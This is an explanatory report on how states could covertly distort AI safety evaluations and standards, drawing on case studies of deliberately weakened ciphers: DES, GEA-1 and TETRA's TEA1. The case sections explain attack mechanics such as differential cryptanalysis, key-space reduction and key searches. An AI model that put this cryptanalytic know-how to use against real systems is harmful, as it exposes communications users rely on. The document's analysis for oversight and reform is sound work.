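# Protecting AI safety standards and evaluation bodies from covert state influence

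## Standards, AI evaluations and covert state influence

A government covertly influences a technical standard or safety test when it acts to change the standard or the test result while hiding its role, its purpose or the effect. The best-known cases come from cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages, where intelligence agencies secretly weakened systems that other people relied on. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI models and write guidance on how to test them. The US testing body works alongside one of the agencies involved in the cryptographic cases. This raises the questions of how a state could distort an AI test without anyone noticing and which of the defences that cryptographers built would help.

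### How a standard is made

A standard is a published technical specification that products follow, by choice or because a law or a buyer requires it. In cryptography, a standard sets out the exact steps a phone or browser follows to scramble a message. Standards bodies, which write and approve these documents, include ISO at the international level, ETSI in Europe and the IETF for the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department, writes standards for the federal government that much of the world also uses.

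Procedures vary by body, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* reduces them to six stages: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and review, generally at least every five years. At ISO, the national standards bodies on the relevant committee vote on a proposal over three months. It needs a simple majority of the participating members, and at least five of them must actively support the work and nominate experts. A working group of experts then writes the draft. Some bodies open their drafts to public comment, while others consult only their members or a selected group.

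NIST has the final say over its own documents. NIST (2016) says that in its cryptographic work it announces a need, studies possible solutions, publishes a draft and takes comments, typically for 30 to 90 days. The agency promises to post and answer the comments, as far as the law allows, and to explain every substantive change. The Secretary of Commerce approves the most formal documents, the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), and NIST issues its other guidelines on its own authority.

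Certification and purchasing requirements lead companies to build standards into their products. Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) are mandatory for US federal systems outside national security, so companies that want to sell to those customers must implement them, and a government validation programme checks the encryption. These companies then have little reason to make a separate version for other customers. Kostyuk and Landau's *Dueling Over DUAL_EC_DRBG* notes that industries often adopt FIPS for private use, including outside the United States. A weakness in a US standard can therefore affect buyers in countries that had no vote on it.

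Defaults widen the reach further, because most engineers and users keep the settings they are given. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, is an example. It needs a large prime number of a particular form, and many implementations reuse the same one. Buchanan, in *Nobody But Us*, an essay on American signals intelligence, cites an estimate that a supercomputer costing several hundred million dollars could crack one such prime a year. Cracking a single prime would expose two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, and cracking one more would expose around a fifth of the encryption that commonly protects web traffic. This weakness arose without tampering, because implementers reused a convenient default. The figures date from the mid-2010s and should not be taken as current, but the mechanism is general.

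### How an AI evaluation runs

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The steps below largely follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers tests in which software grades the answers.

The evaluator first decides what to measure, for example the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and chooses tasks that represent it. Tasks that are too easy or too hard do not distinguish between models. A model trained on the questions will score higher than it would on unseen ones. One remedy is a hidden test set, which the evaluator keeps secret so that developers cannot train on it. NIST runs a programme on this principle, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

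The evaluator next needs access to the model. Often the developer or a cloud company runs it on its own machines, and the evaluator sends it questions remotely. Two companies can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. Evaluators may not detect this from total scores alone, so the network advises them to compare early results with published ones and investigate large gaps. The evaluator also has to record whether the model's safeguards, which make it refuse harmful requests, were on or off.

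A model's score depends heavily on the prompts and settings the evaluator uses. Finding the ones that bring out the ability in question is called *elicitation*. An evaluator who does too little of it will underestimate the model, while one who tunes too much on the same questions will overestimate it. The network therefore suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. The evaluator does not look at this last group while tuning. If the model acts as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, the evaluator must also choose the tools and build a closed environment around them.

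A simple program then grades the answers if it can. If not, a second language model marks them against written criteria, and people check a sample of its marks. The scoring rule matters as much as the marker. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. If the rule allows only one attempt, the model's expected score is 10 per cent. If the rule counts the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who sees only one could form a very different impression of the model from a reader who sees only the other.

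A score leads to a decision only when somebody compares it with a threshold, such as a level of hacking ability that triggers extra precautions. The threshold can be public or secret; under Executive Order 14409, the director of the US National Security Agency applies a classified one. Finally, the evaluator writes a report, which should give the model version, the settings and the statistical uncertainty. The network also recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs. It describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister agree on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model.

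NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". An evaluator can therefore depart from common practice for innocent reasons, which makes a deliberate departure harder to recognise.

An evaluation institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science dates from November 2024 and brings together nine countries and the European Union. The British member is the UK AI Security Institute. The American member, called "the US centre" here, is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

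The US centre writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also tests models. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, along with national-security tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes items on named models, among them GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because the centre both helps develop standards and tests models, a distortion in its methods could affect its own results and those of anyone who copies its methods.

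### The NSA's two missions

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects those of the US government. On a web page archived in 2008, NSA described these as two national missions under Executive Order 12333 of 1981, and called them signals intelligence and "information assurance" for systems critical to national security.

For most of the history of codebreaking, breaking an adversary's codes did not conflict with protecting one's own. Buchanan illustrates this with two cipher machines from the Second World War, the German Enigma and the American SIGABA. The Allies could attack Enigma and protect SIGABA because each side had its own equipment. Today governments, companies and criminals use the same operating systems and encryption. If the NSA finds a flaw in a common product and keeps it secret, it can read an adversary's messages, but American users stay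 exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Telling the manufacturer protects those users but gives up at least some of the intelligence.

The agency has dealt with this dilemma by assuming that some weaknesses are safe to leave open because only the United States can use them. This assumption is called "nobody but us", often shortened to NOBUS. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of a flaw that takes "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement" to exploit. He thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to try to get such a flaw fixed. The advantage can also come from access to the cables that carry the world's traffic, legal authority over American companies, or knowledge of a *back door*, a deliberate weakness that lets those who know of it defeat a system's protection.

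There is a reasonable case for this approach, which allowed the NSA to close off the easier forms of interception while keeping the hardest ones for itself. Buchanan judges that it worked well for a time. But every version of it depends on a lead that can disappear, because rivals build bigger computers and a back door stays exclusive only while its details stay secret. The agency also has to estimate what its foreign counterparts can do, which they try to hide, and it has an interest in concluding that they cannot do much. Buchanan concluded that the era of "nobody but us" was quickly coming to an end.

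### Sabotage, suspicion, politics and advice

An agency that breaks ciphers knows a great deal about what makes them strong, and a standards body that ignored it would probably write worse standards. *Legitimate expert advice* of this sort is routine. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. NIST undertakes to acknowledge publicly every contribution that significantly affects a standard, and to name the agency behind an algorithm even when the law forbids naming the individual designer. It also admits "the possibility for tension" between its mission to spread strong cryptography and the missions of law enforcement and national security agencies. The advice is legitimate because its source is disclosed and outsiders can check whether it is sound; without disclosure, the same monthly meetings could serve as a channel for sabotage.

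*Open political control* is the use of public authority to direct a standards or testing body. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute under a new name in June 2025. A minister can also change such a body's priorities or cut its budget. These decisions may damage testing quality as badly as sabotage would, but people can see who made them and can contest them in court, in the legislature or at an election.

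*Proven sabotage* requires evidence, such as internal documents or the findings of an official inquiry, that a state deliberately weakened a system and concealed the fact. The target can be a vendor instead of a standard. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) describes the agreement under which the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly took joint control of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company exported machines with deliberately breakable encryption, and the German side withdrew only at the end of 1993, according to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's oversight delegation.

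*Suspected sabotage* covers cases with a motive, an opportunity and an odd technical choice, but no conclusive evidence of intent. A case can move between categories as evidence arrives. For example, cryptographers raised the possibility of a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had approved, years before press reports in 2013, based on leaked NSA files, strongly supported the suspicion.

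On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). This secrecy alone does not show sabotage. The government's role is public, so on present evidence this is open political control, although the secrecy would make covert influence easier to conceal.

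### Why cryptography is the closest comparison

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a state covertly rigging a public AI evaluation. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports on a lawsuit against US agencies amid claims that the secrecy around the testing framework could hide manipulation and corruption. That is plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has manipulated a test. The lack of a documented case is not very reassuring either, since the cryptographic operations took years or decades to come to light.

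Cryptography is the best available guide partly because the institutions overlap. NIST approved the suspect random-number generator and now houses the US centre. The NSA belongs to the centre's taskforce on national-security testing, which by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also has a key role in the new voluntary testing programme and wants access to "all" models. An AI model good at finding software flaws is useful to both of the NSA's missions, so the old conflict between them is likely to recur.

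The other reason is that leaked files, official inquiries and decades of published research make it possible to follow some weaknesses from the drafting of a text to their discovery and the reforms that followed. Even the aim is on record, as Kostyuk and Landau quote an NSA document about efforts to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". There is no comparable public record for AI evaluations.

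The comparison between cryptography and AI evaluation is weak on public vetting, the defence that has served cryptography best. Kostyuk and Landau attribute the rarity of breaks in approved ciphers largely to public vetting before adoption. Anyone with the skill can attack a cipher for years because its text is fixed, whereas an AI evaluation measures a product that its developer may soon change, often using tasks that must stay secret and machines that outsiders cannot reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and calls for verifiable evidence. A cipher's published specification provides much of that evidence, but an AI evaluator has to produce it and then find a way to let others check it without revealing the questions.

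## The Data Encryption Standard, 1973 to 1998

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the first cipher that the US government published for unclassified use. The NSA secretly advised on its design, and that advice made the cipher stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Outside cryptographers spent much of the next two decades trying to work out its effect.

### A public cipher with a secret adviser

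In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, decided that federal agencies needed a common way to encrypt unclassified data. NBS asked the NSA to evaluate the candidate algorithms because few cryptographic researchers worked anywhere else. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) put the number outside the NSA at fewer than 50. Some NSA technical staff also moved to NBS to work in its new computer security programme, according to *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

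NBS published a call for ciphers in May 1973, but the few responses were unsuitable. It tried again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a cipher. Horst Feistel, an IBM researcher, had already developed a cipher called Lucifer, and the company had formed a team to build on such work after a banking customer asked it to protect the messages between cash machines and the bank's computer.

The NSA already knew IBM's ciphers because IBM had submitted them for classification review during the patenting process. The agency chose not to classify them, and suggested that IBM modify one and offer it to NBS. IBM made the changes before submitting the cipher to NBS, so Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's side of the public argument, could say that the published version was precisely what IBM had submitted, and critics could still say that the NSA had influenced it. NBS published the proposal in March 1975 and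 the finished standard in January 1977.

### The shorter key and the altered tables

DES encrypts 64 bits of a message at a time, using a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds of scrambling. In each round the cipher mixes one half with some of the key bits and passes the result through eight lookup tables called *S-boxes*, each of which takes in six bits and gives out four. It then shuffles the output, combines it with the other half and swaps the two halves.

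The security of DES depends mostly on the S-boxes, its only nonlinear step. If they were linear, an attacker could easily break the cipher by writing it as a set of simple equations and solving them. A designer who wanted to hide a weakness in DES would therefore have had good reason to put it in the S-boxes.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, IBM made two fundamental changes on the NSA's advice. It shortened the key to 56 bits and altered the S-boxes. The new key length was public, but the reasons for the S-box changes were secret. Tuchman told a workshop at NBS in September 1976 that IBM had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and that the NSA had asked the company not to reveal them. The agency had also asked IBM not to discuss its unsuccessful attacks on the cipher.

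### The objections

Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford University, was suspicious before he saw the draft. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls reasoning in 1974 that the NSA would not want a standard that kept it from reading messages, but would get "a terrible black eye" if anyone caught it endorsing a weak one. When the draft came out, he thought the agency had solved this problem with a basic design that might be sound but had few enough possible keys to search them all.

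A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. A brute-force attack tries these values until it finds the right one. Diffie first estimated that a machine that could do this in a week would cost $650 million. He and his colleague Martin Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would take a day. With a million special-purpose chips each testing a million keys a second, their machine would try every possible key in about 20 hours.

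Others at the 1976 workshop disputed the price. Participants in an earlier NBS workshop on hardware had estimated that the machine would cost at least $72 million and could not be finished before 1990. Tuchman thought the machine would cost IBM about $200 million and nobody would build one. Hellman replied that the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so the cipher would not be safe for long even if the high estimates were right. He also said he had information that the NSA had set the key size.

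There were practical arguments for keeping the key at 56 bits. Motorola had told NBS that making the chip 10 per cent more complex would probably delay it by two years, and users who wanted more security could encrypt a message twice. The workshop's mathematics group concluded that 56 bits were acceptable, 64 would have been better and 48 unacceptable. Robert Morris of Bell Labs thought DES was adequate against people with purely economic motives, but not against "those with political or military aims".

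The argument about the S-boxes was harder to settle, because outsiders could not assess a weakness they had not found. Neil Sloane, a mathematician at Bell Labs, noticed that the S-box tables were not random and wanted random ones instead. Morris disagreed because he thought well-designed tables should be better than random ones, but he was shocked that IBM would not discuss the design. John Scantlin's company, Lexar, had analysed the tables and found odd patterns. He said that his staff knew "how the algorithm works, but not why it works", and that the more they studied it, the more uneasy they became.

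Lexar did find one small shortcut. If an attacker can obtain the encryptions of a message and of the same message with every 0 and 1 swapped, each trial can rule out two keys. This cuts the *effective key length*, the number of bits an attacker must search, from 56 to 55. The workshop did not consider a loss of one or two bits significant, although it would have considered a loss of eight to ten significant. The NSA answered Lexar's paper point by point in June 1977. For pattern after pattern, it replied that the structure was interesting but that no security weakness had been discovered. Lexar could not check whether the agency knew more.

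### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated in late 1977, and its staff interviewed officials, IBM employees and outside scientists. Its unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way" and that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions. In the same paragraph, however, the committee wrote that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and indirectly assisted with the S-boxes.

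These findings are consistent only if tampering means altering the cipher without IBM's agreement. The critics had a broader worry, that an agency with an interest in reading messages had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. The committee largely confirmed Hellman's information on that point but cleared the agency of the charge. It declined to settle the scientific dispute about search times, though it reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, NBS and NSA researchers had expected the technology to stay in use for about 30 years.

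Outsiders could not check the committee's reasoning either. Congress had still not released the classified version of the study by 2017, according to *FOI of NSA's cryptanalysis of DES*, a mailing-list post from that year.

*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, Johnson's once-secret work from the NSA's own history programme, gives a better view of the agency's motives. Johnson describes an agency divided over whether to help NBS at all. Some staff argued that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Once the agency had decided to help, the debate turned to minimising the damage, and the key length was set at 56 bits as a compromise. This implies that the NSA had wanted an even shorter key, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that 56 bits was simply a neutral judgement of what commercial users needed.

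### What the S-boxes were for

The secret reason for the tables' design was an attack called *differential cryptanalysis*. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form cannot easily trace one to the other, because unknown key bits enter the calculation in every round. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following two messages at once.

DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If two inputs *a* and *b* meet the same key bits *k*, the key cancels out of the difference between them:

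(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker can therefore track the difference without knowing the key, until it reaches an S-box. From there, the attacker can only work out how likely each output difference is. For any given input difference, an S-box has 32 possible pairs of inputs. If the S-box spread these pairs evenly over the 16 possible output differences, each would occur twice. Real S-boxes spread them less evenly. In one DES S-box, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference in eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who predicts that output difference will be right a quarter of the time.

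The attacker combines likely steps like this one to predict a path through the rounds, then gets the target's machine to encrypt an enormous number of message pairs with the right starting difference. When the encrypted pair has the predicted final difference, it has probably followed the path, and the attacker can work backwards to find some of the key bits.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the method in 1988. Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in an attack on another cipher, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed, including an attack on full DES. That attack needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, fewer than the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys in a brute-force search. This comparison makes the attack look more practical than it is, because a brute-force attacker can use his own machines, while Biham and Shamir's attacker has to get the victim's machine to encrypt all those messages.

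*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally explained the tables by listing their design rules. Don Coppersmith had worked on them at IBM, where the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One rule was that changing a single input bit of an S-box must change at least two output bits, which forces a difference to spread to more S-boxes in neighbouring rounds. Another was that, of the 32 input pairs with any given nonzero difference, at most eight may produce the same output difference, so each S-box the difference passes through cuts the attacker's odds to a quarter or less.

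The attacker's most promising path went through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and IBM chose the S-box tables to make this path as unlikely as it could. The highest remaining probability for the three-box step was 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir's attack has to follow the path for 12 rounds, so the step has to succeed six times. If the steps are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 234⁶, or 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and their attack needed about that many messages.

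Coppersmith was defending his own work and admitted to strong opinions about it. But anyone can check his main claim without trusting him, by testing the published tables against his rules. Hellman, Diffie and colleagues had already worked out several of the rules from the tables in 1976. Coppersmith also conceded a limit of the design, which makes his account more credible. Linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack by Mitsuru Matsui, needed less text than the differential attack, and Coppersmith said a stricter rule would have resisted it better. As far as he could remember, the team had not used that rule.

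IBM had a real reason to keep the rules secret. After talks with the NSA, it decided that publishing them would reveal an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries.

### What the shorter key cost

In a 2011 account that fits this history, the NSA said it wanted to ensure that no attack on the cipher was better than brute force, and to make no unnecessary changes (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). The strength of a cipher that meets the first aim depends only on the length of its key. With a 56-bit key, anyone who could afford a machine to try every key could read the messages. This resembles the "nobody but us" approach, although there appears to be no public confirmation that the NSA built such a machine.

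The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, unveiled the first public machine for cracking DES in July 1998. EFF wanted to rebut officials who said that cracking one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks. It built the machine for less than $250,000 by connecting an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message after 56 hours.

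Finding the key in 56 hours was lucky, because the machine could search only about a quarter of the possible keys in that time and on average would have had to search half. Each extra key bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would have taken the same machine 2⁸, or 256, times as long, which is about 600 days with the same luck. The table gives average times at the same speed.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 88 billion keys a second |
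|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 27 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

A 64-bit key would have multiplied the cost of every search by 256 and given users some years to move to something better, although it would not have kept DES safe for ever, since a richer attacker could buy more chips. Users needed that time because DES was so widespread. EFF cited a survey that had found it in 747 encryption products, between a third and a half of the market. Diffie and Hellman were right that the key length would be the part of the cipher to fail, but they were too pessimistic about timing, at least as far as the public record shows. They expected the cost of a search machine to fall to $200,000 within ten years, and it took about twenty.

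### What outsiders could check

Critics found the real weakness, the key length, within months because it was published and anyone could do the arithmetic. They also had the complete S-box tables, but could not tell whether these contained a hidden strength or a trap door. Differential cryptanalysis was not published until about 15 years after the draft, and Coppersmith did not explain the reasons for the S-box design until four years after that. During that time, the S-boxes drew heavy suspicion, although the secret advice had protected them.

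The shortened key counts as covert influence because the NSA hid its part in the decision. It is not proven sabotage, since the key length was public and IBM agreed to it. The NSA's public assurance is more troubling in retrospect. The agency certified that, to the best of its knowledge, DES was free of any statistical or mathematical weakness. No one has shown that this statement was dishonest, but it did not cover the length of the key. It could therefore reassure users without addressing the most practical way to break the cipher, which was trying every key. NIST adopted its present rules on acknowledging NSA advice only after a later scandal.

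## Weakened ciphers in European phones and police radios

ETSI standardised several European ciphers from the 1990s but kept them secret, so buyers, unlike critics of DES, could not work out what a key search would cost. The ciphers' effective key lengths were far below the advertised ones.

An early example is A5/2, a cipher that protected calls on GSM, the second-generation mobile phone system. *gea implementation* (2021), the notes to an open-source version of two related ciphers, describes A5/2 as a weakened algorithm. Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green presented a real-time attack on it in 1999. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), a paper on police radios, cites A5/2 as a case in which secrecy let a breakable cipher stay in use.

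### GEA-1: 40 bits in a 64-bit key

GPRS brought mobile data to GSM phones, and GEA-1 was its first dedicated cipher. SAGE, ETSI's group of algorithm experts, designed it in 1998. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first analysis in 2021, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. They got the design from an anonymous source and confirmed it against test data and commercial phones.

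GEA-1 is a stream cipher, which means it turns a key into a long string of random-looking bits, the *keystream*, and combines these with the message. It first scrambles the 64-bit key and some public values into a 64-bit seed, then feeds the seed into three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. Each register takes in the whole seed but starts at a different place in it.

Each register on its own can start in any of its possible states, as it should. The weakness appears only when A and C are taken together. They hold 64 bits between them, so they should have close to 2⁶⁴ joint starting states. Beierle and colleagues found that they have only 2⁴⁰, because the seeds fall into groups of 2²⁴, and every seed in a group puts A and C in the same joint state.

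This lets an attacker deal with B separately. The attacker calculates B's output for all 2³² starting states and stores the results in a 44.5-gigabyte table. For each intercepted session, the attacker tries the 2⁴⁰ joint states of A and C, works out what B must have produced to give the observed keystream, and looks for it in the table. The attack needs 65 known bits of keystream, which predictable packet headers can supply. On a cluster of four 64-core processors, the search took 25 minutes on average. A full search for a 64-bit key would cover 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many possibilities and take about 800 years at the same pace.

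To test whether the weakness could be accidental, the team generated a million random pairs of registers with the same sizes as A and C. About 99.8 per cent of the pairs lost fewer than five bits and the worst lost nine, whereas GEA-1 loses 24. The number of pairs fell roughly fourfold with each extra bit lost. If that trend continued, a loss of 24 bits would occur in about one in 200 trillion designs. In *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Amzaleg and Dinur also presume that the designers hid the weakness on purpose.

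The experiment makes chance a very poor explanation for the weakness, but it cannot show who wanted it. The best evidence of who did is ETSI's 1998 design report, which Beierle and colleagues quote. It required the cipher to be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions" and as strong as those restrictions allowed. ETSI's requirements did not specify the restrictions. The evaluators nevertheless concluded that GEA-1 gave "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping".

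The figure of 40 bits may come from French law. A 1998 decree let people use and import encryption without authorisation if trying every key took at most 2⁴⁰ attempts. That limit matches GEA-1 exactly, but the exemption did not cover supply or export. The same decree exempted ordinary civilian mobile phones from authorisation altogether, although exporting base stations still required it. GEA-2, which followed about a year later without the hidden flaw, is better evidence for the export explanation. Charles Brookson said in a 2001 account of GPRS security that easier export laws had allowed the improvement.

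GEA-1 proved hard to remove from phones. The researchers Nohl and Melette broke it on stage in 2011 without publishing the details, and ETSI banned it from phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues still found it in every phone they tested, including an iPhone from 2018. No operator in a survey of 100 relied on it by then, but an attacker with a fake base station could order a phone to switch to GEA-1 and recover the key of an earlier session that a stronger cipher had protected. The industry's certification scheme did not start testing for the cipher's absence until January 2021. ETSI also decided to drop GEA-2 from future phones, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

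### TEA1: 32 bits in an 80-bit key

TETRA is a radio standard for police, emergency services, armed forces and operators of infrastructure such as railways and pipelines. ETSI standardised it in 1995, and more than 100 countries use it. Its four original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, all take an 80-bit key. ETSI published most of the TETRA standard but showed the ciphers only to approved parties that signed non-disclosure agreements. ETSI (2016) still classed the TEA1 specification as confidential in its rules for handling the cipher.

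Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio. The radio stored them in an encrypted module and decrypted it only inside a protected part of its chip. The researchers used software flaws to run their own code on the radio's two processors. They could not read the protected area, but they could send it data and time how long it took to decrypt. They cleared chosen parts of the chip's fast memory beforehand to slow certain steps of the decryption, and worked out the module's key from the delays, a few bits at a time. They then decrypted modules from several versions of the radio's software and recovered TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3.

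TEA1's weakness was plain once researchers could read the cipher. Before producing any keystream, TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, and it uses only those 32 bits from then on. Each 32-bit value corresponds to 2⁴⁸ different 80-bit keys, and an eavesdropper on one channel does not need to know which of them is the real one. The search is therefore about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) times smaller than the advertised key length implies. One consumer graphics card tried every 32-bit value in 52 seconds. At that rate, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

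The attack works on recorded traffic and requires no transmission, so the victim cannot notice it. It also lets an attacker encrypt forged messages. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports the researchers' point that TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, so a radio that has joined a network can inject any messages. ETSI's side has disputed how easily an attacker could do this in practice.

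Midnight Blue told the Dutch national cyber security centre about the TEA1 flaw in December 2021 and went public in July 2023, 28 years after ETSI standardised TETRA. At least one government seems to have known much earlier. According to Hackaday, a leaked 2006 diplomatic cable about US objections to an Italian sale of TETRA radios to Iran described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Researchers in Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and also found the flaw, but did not intend to publish it.

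Secrecy probably hid other problems too. Midnight Blue found a serious flaw in TETRA that affects all of its ciphers and lets an attacker trick a radio into reusing old keystream. Anyone could have found the flaw in the public part of the standard, but Meijer and colleagues suspect that the closed ciphers discouraged researchers from looking.

### Testing the export defence

ETSI did not deny that TEA1 was weak by design, but it did not consider this a back door. ETSI (2023) responded in July that it had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies, and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. A developer of TEA1 told Crypto Museum that the reduction in strength was mandatory for export approval and clearly visible in the code. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that a weakness added to a cipher for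 export is a back door.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's technical committee for TETRA, gave the fullest defence. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Zetter asked him why the committee had accepted such a short key. He answered that ETSI would have preferred a stronger one, but that a cipher with 80 effective bits "wouldn't be exportable".

Export controls were legally binding and ETSI could not waive them, but they were less open than this defence suggests. In France, the criteria for authorising encryption were secret until the late 1990s, and the responsible office gave no reasons for its decisions. A limit on strength also does not explain why the cipher had an 80-bit key. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that ETSI could have complied by openly using a 32-bit key.

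Murgatroyd also argued that customers had a choice, since they should have inferred from the existence of three ciphers that some were stronger than others. But ETSI restricted TEA2 mainly to European public safety bodies, and TEA3 was for similar bodies elsewhere, subject to export approval. Murgatroyd acknowledged that some western European companies had been refused permission to supply TEA3 abroad and had to supply TEA1 instead. So a pipeline operator outside Europe could know that stronger ciphers existed but be unable to buy one.

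Most buyers apparently did not know the effective key length either. Manufacturers knew it, and an ETSI spokeswoman said they could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd conceded that the figure was not public and gave no example of a manufacturer that had disclosed it. Asked why ETSI had not told people, he said the algorithms were private. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of the specification could therefore have known the effective key length of a customer's radios when the customer did not.

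He thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to accept, because EFF's 1998 machine for cracking DES tested keys fast enough to try 2³² of them in a twentieth of a second. Its chips could not run TEA1, but Crypto Museum records that Midnight Blue later broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998.

Export control let governments weaken a standard without tampering with the draft. They could refuse licences for strong ciphers, and the designers would then weaken the ciphers themselves. Governments also had staff among SAGE's members at the time, according to Murgatroyd, who said the designers had "some assistance from some government authorities". The committee responsible for TETRA learned of the shorter key only when SAGE delivered the finished cipher.

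The export laws were open political control, but hiding their effect on the key from buyers made the influence covert. ETSI has admitted that TEA1 was deliberately weakened, although there appears to be no public record of which government set the 32-bit limit. Deliberate weakening of GEA-1 is still only strongly suspected, because the evidence of intent is mathematical and circumstantial.

### ETSI opens its algorithms

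ETSI had already designed three replacements, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and at first planned to keep them secret too. Murgatroyd said that governments had strongly recommended this and that ETSI's board had accepted it on national security grounds. Security experts, customers and some of ETSI's own members objected. Zetter reported in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that about 30 member organisations agreed by consensus in October 2023 to publish the algorithms.

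ETSI (2023) announced the decision on 14 November. It covered all seven ciphers and the algorithms for authentication and key management. ETSI now argued that public scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws before a cipher is in wide use. The specifications followed in 2024. ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specification* (2024), published in July, sets out the three newer ciphers. ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2025), the February 2025 edition for the older ciphers, gives TEA1's key length as 80 bits, but three pages later it refers to "the reduced CK, i.e. the 32 bits".

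Publication quickly brought more short keys to light. Alich and colleagues report that TEA4 and TEA7 also have reduced effective key lengths.

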